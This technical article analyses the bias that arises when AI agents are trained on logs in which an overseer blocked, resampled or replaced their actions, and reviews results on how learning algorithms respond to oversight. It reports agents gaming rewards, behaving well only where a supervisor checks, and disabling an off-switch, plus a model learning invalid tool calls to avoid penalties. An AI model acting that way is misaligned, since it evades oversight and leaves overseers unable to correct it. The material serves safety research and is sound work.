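# Training on Logs in Which an Overseer Changed the AI Agent's Actions: Bias and Its Correction

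## What an agent's log records when an overseer changes its actions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and act on the results, often for dozens of steps without human input. Some of those commands can destroy data or leak secrets, so developers increasingly place an overseer between the agent and the computer. The overseer may be another model, a fixed rule or a person, and it can stop a command or replace it with a different one. The system keeps a log of the run, and developers may later want to train the next version of the agent on it. Because the log mixes the agent's behaviour with the overseer's, training on it can teach the agent something the developers did not intend.

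Suppose a coding agent has to get a failing test to pass. It could fix the fault in the code, mark the test to be skipped, or delete the test database on the guess that stale data cause the failure. It chooses the deletion, and the overseer flags it. The deletion is the proposed action, and whatever then takes effect on the computer is the executed action. Without an overseer, the two would always be the same.

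The log's contents depend on the type of intervention. Under editing, a more trusted model writes a replacement action, such as a correction to the source file, and the system runs it. If the log keeps only executed actions, the agent will appear to have met a failing test and fixed the code, and the deletion it proposed will be missing. Under resampling, the system discards the deletion and has the same agent choose again until a choice passes or the attempts run out. The new choice might be to skip the test. The agent did produce that action, but only after the overseer had rejected its first choice, so over many runs the log will contain more skipping and fixing than the agent would have done by itself. Under deferral, the step goes to a person or another system. The log may then contain the deletion with someone's approval, a command that the person typed, or a run that ends with the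 test still failing.

### Policies, returns and two ways of training

The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, and it gives a probability to each action in each state. The state is everything available to the agent at a step: the instruction, the files it has read, and the results of earlier commands. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply these terms to individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. For an agent under oversight, it is more convenient to treat a whole command as one action, because the overseer decides on whole commands. The return is the score that a trajectory earns. For a coding agent, it may be whether the tests pass at the end.

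Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to include an overseer. In the standard model, the executed action is sampled directly from the agent's policy π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Their version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that a is executed in s when the agent has policy π. This function represents everything the overseer does. It can depend on the whole policy as well as the sampled action, so it also covers an overseer who inspects the internals of a neural network before letting it act. In work on learning from recorded data, the rule that generated a log is more commonly called the logging policy, written μ here. With an overseer present, μ is the joint product of agent and overseer, so it can differ from π even though the agent made the first proposal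 at every step.

Developers can train on a log in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning makes the recorded outputs more probable. It needs no score, and it works the same way whoever produced the output: given the edited step above, it makes fixing the code more likely. Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make sampled actions more or less probable according to the return that followed. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) sets out the usual form, in which each action carries a weight called the advantage:

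A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the current policy would choose there. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable. With these weights, the average update points exactly in the direction that raises expected return, provided the samples came from the policy under training.

Because of that proviso, researchers distinguish on-policy data, which come from the policy being trained, from off-policy data, which come from any other policy. The label can change. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) counts a run as on-policy in the round that produced it and as off-policy when a later round reuses it. Off-policy methods can use far more material, including human demonstrations and the output of conventional controllers, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026)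 warns that they tend to be less stable and slower to converge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, states that another model's trajectories are fine for supervised fine-tuning and for learning from preference pairs but invalid for on-policy reinforcement learning, whose algorithms compare the new and old probabilities of each sampled action and assume that the old policy was the learner's own.

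An overseen log fits neither category well, because most of its steps are the agent's own but a few come from elsewhere. The log may not mark which are which.

### Where such logs come from

Training on deployment logs can capture what simulations leave out. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on production use. They write that they can simulate a computer fairly well, but that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. Each training cycle collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and produces a new version in about five hours. In a live comparison, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The short cycle is also meant to keep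 the data on-policy, or nearly so. This addresses data going stale, but an overseer can still make a log off-policy as it is being recorded.

The same team at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. No overseer was involved, but an overseer that removes proposals before anyone records them could leave a similar gap in the training data.

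Supervised fine-tuning also draws on deployment logs. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) builds part of its training set from failed production traces that a person or a model has corrected. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning each generation of a model on validated traces from earlier generations significantly improved its planning. The paper predicts that future training data will include traces from earlier agents.

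Overseers have become a normal part of these deployments. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system in which a guardrail model reads each plan before the agent carries it out and answers "proceed", "update" or "refuse". After an "update", the agent receives written feedback in a temporary context and revises its plan, and the guardrail checks the revision, up to a fixed number of attempts. Only the accepted plan, its action and the result enter the lasting history. The revised action therefore appears to follow directly from the previous step, although the agent wrote it after reading the rejected plan and the feedback on it. Training on this history would pair the action with a state in which the agent had not chosen it.

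Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handles a block differently. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives the denial as the result of its attempted command, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands control to a person, or ends the process if no one is available. The denial becomes part of the state from which the agent chooses its next action, so a log that preserves the denial includes the true context for that action. The two systems would therefore record the same blocked deletion quite differently, although both send feedback and ask for another attempt.

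Agents now produce logs of this kind at scale. Automatic review became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Interventions are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area that needs no approval, and 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports a higher rate at Cursor, where the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it receives. Cursor also runs a training loop on production data, but its accounts of the reviewer and the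 training don't explain how blocked proposals enter the training.

The problem matters even at these small rates. Sessions are long, and Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one company using Claude Code contained at least one denial. Interventions also cluster on particular actions, such as deletions, the use of stray credentials and changes to production systems. An overseer that changes few steps overall may still change almost everything the log records about those actions.

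Overseers also flag inconsistently. In tests by Anthropic, the full review process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real internal traffic and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The flag probability q is the chance that the overseer flags a given action in a given state. When q for the deletion is high but below one, the log contains some deletions, but fewer than the agent proposed. Some harmless actions are also missing from the log because the overseer sometimes flags them.

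### Three places where the record can go wrong

When an overseer changes an agent's action, the change affects the recorded action, the result attached to it, and every later state in the run. Each of these can distort training in a different way.

The overseer's changes distort how often each action appears in the log. Without them, the agent would have deleted the database at one rate and fixed the code at another, and the log records neither rate. Supervised fine-tuning on executed actions pulls the agent toward the rates in the log, μ. How far μ is from π depends on the kind of intervention and on q.

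The outcome is distorted because the next state and the reward always come from the executed action, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) stress in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that replace a controller's unsafe actions with safe ones. Some training set-ups nevertheless record the proposed action. In the example, the log would then pair "delete the database" with the passing test that the trusted model's fix produced, and a policy gradient could make deletion more likely. If the log records the fix instead, the action matches the result, but the agent did not propose that action.

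Mismatched outcomes can also affect steps that nobody flagged. Suppose the agent decided to work on a shared database when it could have made a copy, and the overseer intervened several steps later. The run succeeds, and the earlier decision gets part of the credit. Without the overseer, the same decision might have led to lost data. The log accurately records the step the agent freely chose, but the return that follows depends on the overseer's actions as well as the agent's.

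An intervention also distorts the states that come after it. Once the trusted model's fix has run, the agent continues in a working repository. If the deletion had gone through, the agent would have faced an empty database and perhaps a string of new errors, and the log contains no example of how it would have responded. Zhao and colleagues describe this mechanism in text, where each chosen token becomes part of the next state, so a small change can redirect everything after it. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied coding agents, whose runs can last up to 80 turns, and found that the states reached by a weaker "student" model and a stronger "expert" diverged further as the runs went on. One reason is that an agent reads its whole history, including its own earlier reasoning, before each action. In one run,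 the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then took over, found it and fixed it. The student might seldom have reached the late states of that run alone.

The comparison is between two models, not between one agent with and without an overseer, and editing a single command may change a run much less than a complete handover does. But even one edit puts someone else's work into the history that the agent reads at every later step.

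The distortions can occur separately. An intervention at the last step of a run cannot affect later states, because there are none. A log of proposed actions can preserve the agent's own choices at each recorded state but pair them with the wrong results. Resampling from an unchanged state gives each executed action its true immediate result, but it changes how often each action appears and where the run goes next. Correcting one distortion may therefore leave another. For example, restoring the agent's own action rates at a single step does not correct the states that the run reached later.

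Whether any of this is an error depends on the purpose of the training, since a developer who wants the agent to behave as corrected may want the overseer's changes in the data. The first question is when training on such a log biases the agent, in which direction, and relative to what goal. The second is whether off-policy corrections, which adjust for the gap between μ and π, can fix any such bias when trajectories are long and the policy is a large language model.

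## Which actions end up in the log under editing, resampling and deferral

The answers to both questions depend on the logging policy μ, which Langlois and Everitt call the empirical policy. This policy depends on π, each action's flag probability q, and what the system does after a flag.

Take the coding agent with the failing test. Suppose it fixes the code (action A) with probability 0.6, skips the test (B) with probability 0.3 and deletes the database (C) with probability 0.1. The overseer flags a fix 5% of the time, a skip 50% of the time and a deletion 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the flagging is far heavier than in deployed systems, which makes the effects easier to see. The overall flag rate F is the sum of π(a)q(a) over the actions:

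F = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275

A given deletion is much more likely to be flagged than a given skip, but the agent proposes skips three times as often as deletions, so more than half of the flags are on skips.

### Editing

Under editing, an action can reach the log by two routes. Either the agent proposes it and the overseer lets it through, or the overseer flags some proposal and the editor writes that action instead. If the editor chooses from its own distribution e and ignores the proposal, then:

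μ(a) = π(a)(1 − q(a)) + F·e(a)

Suppose the editor is a trusted model that fixes the code with probability 0.9 and skips the test with probability 0.1. Fixes then make up 0.57 + 0.2475 = 0.8175 of the log, skips 0.15 + 0.0275 = 0.1775, and deletions 0.005, a twentieth of the rate at which the agent proposed them. About 30% of the logged fixes and 15% of the logged skips come from the editor.

Many editors do see the proposal and try to repair it. The last term then becomes a sum over proposals b, Σ π(b)q(b)e(a | b). An editor that makes the smallest acceptable change might turn a deletion into a skip and a flagged skip into a fix, and return a flagged fix unchanged. With the same agent and overseer, fixes would make up 0.75 of the log and skips 0.245. Calculating μ under editing therefore requires knowing how the editor behaves, as well as the agent's policy and the flag rates.

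### Resampling

When the agent draws again after each flag, every attempt has probability π(a)(1 − q(a)) of ending with action a and probability F of leading to another attempt. Adding up the attempts gives the series 1 + F + F² + …, which equals 1/(1 − F), so:

μ(a) = π(a)(1 − q(a)) / (1 − F)

Under resampling, the log in the example consists of fixes (0.786), skips (0.207) and deletions (0.007), all chosen by the agent. An action becomes more common than under π if its flag probability q is below the average F, and rarer if it is above. The distortion comes from differences in q between actions, so an overseer that flagged every action at the same rate, however high, would leave π unchanged. Under editing, the same overseer would still replace a share F of the steps with the editor's choices, so the distortion also grows with the number of interventions.

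The formula assumes that each new draw comes from the same state. If the agent reads feedback on its rejected plan before drawing again, as in the TRIAD system of Sun and colleagues, the second draw comes from a different distribution. The formula also assumes that the overseer makes a new decision each time. If it instead makes one independent decision about each of the three actions and repeats it whenever that action comes up, it rejects all three in 2.4% of cases, and no number of draws will then produce a pass. Under these fixed decisions, the share of skips falls from 21% to 18%.

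Most systems limit the number of attempts. With at most k draws, a share F^k of steps uses them all up, and a fallback distribution f supplies the action:

μ(a) = π(a)(1 − q(a)) · (1 − F^k)/(1 − F) + F^k·f(a)

Setting k = 1 and using the editor as the fallback gives the editing formula, and a very large k gives the formula for unlimited resampling. With three draws, about 2% of steps reach the fallback, but the choice of fallback strongly affects how often rare actions appear in the log. Deletions stay at 0.7% of the log if the editor takes over but double to 1.4% if the system runs the last flagged draw, because more than a third of flagged draws are deletions.

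Another design draws k actions at once and runs the one that looks least suspicious. In work on language models this is best-of-n sampling, with low suspicion as the score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived its exact distribution. Let R(a) be the probability that a single draw is at least as suspicious as a, and R⁺(a) the probability that it is strictly more suspicious. Then:

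μ(a) = R(a)^k − R⁺(a)^k

The system runs action a when all k draws are at least as suspicious as a but not all are more suspicious. With q as the measure of suspicion and three draws, fixes make up 0.936 of the logged actions, skips 0.063 and deletions 0.001. The shift is much larger than under resampling because the system selects among draws at every step, even when the first draw would have passed.

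The derivation assumes that no two actions have the same score, but a monitor that gives whole-number ratings will often produce ties. The proof in *BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-n output, handles ties by keeping the first of the draws that share the best score. Tied actions then keep their original proportions relative to each other. If fixing and skipping had the same score, they would appear in the log with probabilities 0.666 and 0.333 after three draws.

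*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the ratio μ/π using only an action's rank among the agent's draws. With k draws, the ratio is a sum of k terms, none greater than one, so no action can become more than k times as common as it was under π. Rare actions with very low suspicion come close to that limit. If the agent pointlessly rereads a file in 1% of steps and no other action looks as harmless, rereading would make up 9.6% of the log after resampling with ten draws. Schweisthal and colleagues observed a related problem on school mathematics questions. As the number of draws rose, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, but its accuracy could peak and then fall.

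### Deferral

Let α(a), ρ(a) and ω(a) be the probabilities that a person approves a flagged action a, replaces it or ends the run, and let h be the distribution of the person's own replacements. Then:

μ(a) = π(a)[1 − q(a)(1 − α(a))] + D·h(a), where D = Σ π(b)q(b)ρ(b)

Approval has the same effect on the log as a lower flag probability. If the person approved every action, μ would equal π no matter how often the overseer raised a flag. Replacement is editing by a person, and h also depends on the proposed action if the person sees it before choosing a replacement.

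Unlike the other operations, ending the run leaves the step with no executed action and the run with no later steps. The probabilities μ(a) therefore add up to less than one, and the missing share is Σ π(b)q(b)ω(b). Suppose the person approves every flagged fix, replaces every flagged skip with a fix and ends the run at every flagged deletion. Then 75% of steps are fixes, 15% are skips, 0.5% are deletions, and 9.5% end the run. If the agent faced the same choice at every step, only 14% of runs would get through twenty steps, so the late steps in the log would all come from a small share of the runs.

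| Operation | Fix (A) | Skip (B) | Delete (C) | Run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (π) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | – |
| Editing, proposal ignored | 0.818 | 0.178 | 0.005 | – |
| Editing, smallest change | 0.750 | 0.245 | 0.005 | – |
| Resampling until a pass | 0.786 | 0.207 | 0.007 | – |
| Three draws, then the last flagged one | 0.772 | 0.214 | 0.014 | – |
| Least suspicious of three | 0.936 | 0.063 | 0.001 | – |
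| Deferral, as described above | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

Editing, resampling and deferral all make deletions rare in the log, but they spread the remaining probability differently. Skips make up 6% to 25% of the log, depending on the operation. An action with q = 1 would disappear under editing or resampling, unless the editor or the fallback put it back.

### The same shifts in safe reinforcement learning

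Research on safe reinforcement learning, much of it about robots and vehicles, studies simpler versions of the same operations. The safety check usually either accepts or rejects an action outright, so q is zero or one. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into replacement, masking and projection, and compare how each changes the distribution of actions.

Replacement corresponds to editing. Some systems replace an unsafe action with one drawn uniformly from the permitted set, which adds the same amount of probability to every permitted action. If the editor in the example chose evenly between fixing and skipping, each would gain 0.1375 in probability, and skips would reach 0.2875, almost their rate without an overseer. Other systems always fall back on one failsafe action, which the log over-represents as a result. If the failsafe action were stopping and reporting to the user, it would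 make up 27.5% of the log even if the agent had never proposed it.

Masking removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For a finite list of actions, the formula is the same as for resampling with every q equal to zero or one, so the two procedures differ only in execution. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that, for language models, drawing and rejecting gives exact samples from the rescaled distribution without checking every option first. This matters for a coding agent because nobody can list all the commands it might write.

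Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which requires some measure of distance between actions. Every forbidden proposal is moved to the edge of the permitted set, so probability concentrates there. Suppose an agent chooses how many old records to delete, with a limit of 100. If a fifth of its proposals exceed the limit, a fifth of the log will show deletions of exactly 100 records, and the agent will appear to favor that number even if it rarely proposed it.

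Projection also destroys information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "action aliasing" for the case in which several unsafe actions become the same safe action and so earn the same return. A proposal to delete 101 records and a proposal to delete 10,000 would leave identical log entries. The same happens when an overseer edits a coding agent's commands and one standard correction replaces many different proposals. The original proposals cannot be recovered from a log of executed actions alone.

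The executed actions are off-policy under both replacement and projection. Replacement still performed best on average in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, but such results also depend on which action gets the credit.

### How the shift grows over a run

The formulas so far describe a single step, but the differences multiply over a run. If the agent faced the three-way choice twenty times, a run of only fixes would have a probability of 0.004% without an overseer and 1.8% under editing, about 490 times as much. At least one deletion would occur in 88% of runs without an overseer and in 10% of edited runs, so the states that follow a deletion are also rarer in the edited log.

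*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this change in states. In its setting, an expert takes over from the learner at each step with probability β, so the expert stays out of all T steps with probability (1 − β)^T. The paper measures the change by summing the absolute differences between the probabilities of visiting each state with and without the expert. This sum can never exceed 2, and in this setting it is at most 2(1 − (1 − β)^T), which is no larger than 2Tβ.

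The same argument applies to an overseer, because runs with and without one can be identical up to the first intervention. At a flag rate of 2% per step, 87% of 100-step runs contain at least one intervention, and the upper bound on the gap is 1.73 out of a possible 2, which rules out very little. The true gap may be far smaller, for instance if the agent soon returns to the situation it would have been in anyway.

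Ross and colleagues also saw a controller fail in states missing from its training data. They trained it to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* on runs by a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The data contained no examples of standing right next to one, and the controller often got stuck there. However, intervention may sometimes broaden the data instead of narrowing it. In another version, the learner played and the planner supplied the correct moves as training labels. When the planner also took some of the turns in early rounds, the average distance was 3,030, slightly better than the 2,980 reached when the learner played alone after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner freed Mario from places where he was stuck, so the runs covered more varied ground.

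### Keeping only untouched runs

Few runs may be left if a developer tries to avoid these problems by training only on runs in which the overseer never stepped in, where every action is the agent's own and every result belongs to the action that caused it. At the example's flag rate, about 0.16% of 20-step runs (0.725^20) have no flag. At a flag rate of 2%, 13% of 100-step runs have none.

The remaining runs, which the overseer left untouched, are also a biased sample. In Ross and colleagues' setting, the expert's turns came at random, so the untouched runs were a fair sample of the learner's behaviour. An overseer reacts to what the agent proposes, so a run is more likely to stay untouched if the agent happened to avoid suspicious actions. For a one-step run, dropping the flagged cases gives exactly the resampling distribution, in which deletions make up 0.7% of actions, compared with 10%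 of the agent's proposals.

For longer runs, the selection also depends on what happens later. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a theoretical paper on forcing language models to follow a grammar, gives the general rule. Among the sequences that survive to the end, the probability of each choice is proportional to its original probability times the chance of surviving after it. For an overseen agent, the share of action a at a given step of the untouched runs is proportional to:

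π(a)(1 − q(a))·S(a)

where S(a) is the probability that the rest of the run draws no flag once a has taken effect. Resampling at each step leaves out S(a). The two distributions agree only if every action that can pass leaves the same chance of an untouched finish.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, show the difference with three binary digits. A model produces each digit at random, and exactly one digit must be a 1. Generating whole sequences and discarding the failures leaves 001, 010 and 100 equally likely. Only blocking impossible digits during generation gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a 1 can only be followed by 00.

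In the coding example, suppose that ten more steps follow the choice. Each step has a 2% chance of being flagged after a fix and a 10% chance after a skip or a deletion, because the agent then has to work around an unsolved problem. The untouched runs then begin with a fix 90% of the time and a skip 10% of the time, compared with 79% and 21% under resampling. The overseer treated the first step the same way in both cases, but later flags removed many of the runs that began with a skip.

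In constrained text generation, whole-sequence rejection gives the distribution people want, which is the model's own distribution given that the output is valid. However, it can discard nearly all samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a case in which only 2 of 500 samples satisfied the grammar. With an overseen agent, whole-sequence rejection gives the agent's distribution given that none of its actions were flagged. This differs both from π and from the way the agent and overseer behave together.

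Filtering whole runs by another criterion also discards sound steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used about 25,000 runs by a coding agent. The usual filter, which keeps only runs that pass the task's tests, discards 61% of them. In a sample of the failed runs, a critic model marked only 7.1% of steps as harmful. That figure is probably too low, since the critic found just 28% of the steps that people had labelled harmful, and a manual check of 20 runs found mistakes in up to 24% of steps. Even at that higher rate, most of the discarded steps were sound. An overseer's flag is a different criterion from a failed test, but dropping a 100-step run because of one flag also discards 99 steps that weren't flagged.

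Filtering out affected runs would discard little data at the flag rates seen in some deployments. At the Codex rate of seven denials in 10,000 actions, 93% of 100-step runs would have no denials if denials were independent. If denials cluster, even more runs have none at the same average rate, but the losses are concentrated in particular kinds of work. The filtered dataset could keep nearly all ordinary coding sessions but lose most of those in which the agent handled credentials or changed a production system.

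## Bias depends on which policy one wants to learn

Whether the missing deletions matter depends on what a developer wants from the log. The developer may want the best agent for a system that keeps the same overseer, or the best agent for a system with no overseer. Or the developer may not want to change the agent yet and only need an accurate estimate of how it behaves alone, perhaps to decide whether it still needs supervision.

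A single log can be right for one of these goals and wrong for the others. In the coding example, let fixing the code earn a reward of 1, skipping the test 0.5 and deleting the database −5. Acting alone, the agent earns on average:

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.25

When a trusted model replaces flagged actions without regard to the proposal, the average in the log is:

0.8175 × 1 + 0.1775 × 0.5 + 0.005 × (−5) = 0.88

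For a developer who will keep the overseer, 0.88 is accurate, because the agent and overseer together earn that much. As an estimate of what the agent would earn alone, it is three and a half times the true value. Resampling gives nearly the same figure, 0.86, even though every action in that log is the agent's own.

In this one-step case, the log still contains most of the information needed for a correct estimate. The reward recorded for each executed action is accurate, but the actions appear at different frequencies than they would under the agent's own policy. Weighting the three rewards by the agent's own probabilities gives 0.25, while weighting them by the actions' shares of the log gives 0.88. Correcting the estimate requires a record of the agent's probabilities and enough logged deletions to measure the reward for a deletion, and only one step in 200 here is a deletion.

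Finding the best agent to run with the editor in place requires knowing how much each proposal is worth. A proposal receives its own reward if it passes and the editor's average, 0.95, if the overseer flags it. Proposing a fix is then worth 0.9975, a skip 0.725 and a deletion 0.6525. Fixing the code is best with or without the overseer, but a deletion is worth 6 less than a fix when the agent acts alone and only about 0.35 less under editing.

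That difference can change the best policy. Suppose the fault is too hard for the agent, so it can only skip the test or delete the database. Alone, it should skip. Under an overseer that flags deletions with probability q, proposing one is the better choice whenever:

0.95q − 5(1 − q) > 0.725

Once q exceeds about 0.962, the agent does best by proposing the deletion and letting the trusted model fix the code. That policy isn't a mistake for a developer who will always keep the overseer, but it is about the worst possible for one who plans to remove the overseer.

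### Why some algorithms ignore the overseer

Langlois and Everitt worked out which of these goals common reinforcement learning algorithms optimize for. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, combines the overseer's function P(a | π, s) with a reward function R and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. The algorithm adjusts π, which they call the virtual policy to distinguish it from the empirical policy μ. Several definitions of the optimal policy are equivalent without an overseer but differ when there is one.

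The most direct way to define the desired policy is reward maximisation, which selects the policy with the highest actual return. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies, scoring each by the total reward it collects, and moving toward the better ones. Because the overseer affects the total, the policy adapts to it fully. It can choose actions the overseer is less likely to change and steer toward states where the overseer interferes less. The resulting policy is the best one for a system that keeps the overseer.

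Most reinforcement learning algorithms use more of the structure of a run. Q-learning, one of the best known, estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action from the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the agent proposes a deletion and the overseer replaces it with a fix. The algorithm updates the value of the fix, using the reward and the next state that the fix produced. For the value of that next state, it uses the value of the best action there, whether or not the overseer would allow that action. The equation does not contain the function P, so its solution is the optimal policy for the same environment without an overseer. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to this solution when the states and actions fit in a finite table and every action keeps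 occurring in every state. An overseer can violate the last condition by blocking some actions altogether.

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, values the next state by an action that the policy chooses there, which need not be the best one. With an overseer, there are two ways to do this. Virtual Sarsa draws a fresh action from π just for the calculation and never executes it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π

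This is the virtual policy value objective, which again does not contain P. If the policy gradually settles on its highest-valued actions, Virtual Sarsa reaches the same solution as Q-learning.

Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that took effect, so a′ comes from μ. This is the empirical policy value objective, under which Q(s, a) becomes the true expected return if a takes effect now and the overseer remains in place afterwards. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest Q as if that action were certain to take effect. It therefore accounts for future interventions but not for the one its current choice may trigger.

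This mixture can leave the algorithm with no stable policy. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, the overseer overrides an action only when the policy chooses it with probability one. If the policy chooses it with any lower probability, that action has the highest value, so the policy should always choose it. But once it does, the overseer overrides the action, which makes it worse than an alternative.

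| Objective | Algorithm | How it values the next step | Response to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Only through the return of the whole run | Adapts fully |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | By the best available action | Ignores it |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from π | Ignores it |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | By the executed action | Adapts to later interventions only |

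Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine how it responds to changed actions. In the table, Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, yet they reach the same policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but they adapt in different ways. These results contradict earlier experiments by Jan Leike and colleagues, which had suggested that on-policy algorithms adapt to changed actions and off-policy algorithms ignore them. An on-policy algorithm learns about the policy it is following, but under an overseer that could mean π or μ.

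The two Sarsa equations can also evaluate an agent without changing it. If π stays fixed, the virtual equation gives the agent's value when it acts alone, and the empirical equation gives its value with the overseer. The virtual equation extends the reweighting in the one-step example to whole runs. The accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the log covers the actions the agent would take and the states it would reach without help.

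### Three small environments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in environments small enough for training to converge. In one of these, Simulation-Oversight, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent is in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

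Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both learned to choose reality and to exploit the flaw everywhere. Without a supervisor, that policy would earn an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, the maximum. With the supervisor aborting every real attempt, it earns −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learned that real tasks end in an abort and chose the simulation, earning an average of 0.6. It still exploited the flaw, because its values for the current action did not reflect the supervisor's check. A policy that completes the task properly in both places would have earned 1.8. The evolution strategy earned the most, 2.7, by learning to behave well where the supervisor checked. Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

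Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Algorithms that ignore the overseer, as these two do, get lower returns under oversight, but their behaviour shows more plainly what the reward function encourages.

The other two environments, adapted from Leike and colleagues, are grids that the agent crosses to reach a goal. In Off-Switch, when the agent reaches a certain point on the grid, a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, unless it has already pressed a button that disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent earns a small reward for moving over a bottle of whisky on its path, but afterwards 90% of its moves are replaced by random ones, mostly away from the goal.

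A developer would want an agent that leaves the button alone and avoids the whisky, but none of the algorithms produced one. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but pressed the button. Some Virtual Sarsa runs wavered between strategies in Off-Switch, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. In the model, the supervisor's interruption and the effect of the whisky both replace the agent's action, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other.

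The developer can influence which policy the algorithm learns by choosing which action to record. If the whisky data record the move that the agent attempted instead of the random move that took effect, the replacement becomes part of the environment's response to the attempt, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the change depends on nothing but the state and the attempted action. It fails in Simulation-Oversight, where the supervisor's decision depends on what the policy would do in a different state.

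For language models, the main gap in this work is how policy-gradient algorithms behave. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, on only one single-step problem. Its three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an artificial overseer executed an action less often the more strongly the policy preferred it. REINFORCE learned to choose the two better actions about equally often and received a reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Without the overseer, REINFORCE's policy would have received about 0.51, half the reward of the best action, so it was neither the best policy with the overseer nor the best without it. No realistic overseer behaves like this one, and Langlois and Everitt left the general behaviour of REINFORCE open.

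Langlois and Everitt also used causal diagrams to describe how an algorithm might adapt to an overseer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) later redrew the main diagram because the original could suggest that the agent observes the override before it acts. In the new version, the agent observes only the state, and the override influences its policy through training. The paper also showed that conclusions from such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing the environment do not depend on one another or on the agent's policy. If developers retune a monitor whenever the agent changes, the overseer's rule depends on the policy, and the diagrams become unreliable. Langlois and Everitt's equations and convergence proofs do not depend on the diagrams.

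### Learning as if interruptions will stop

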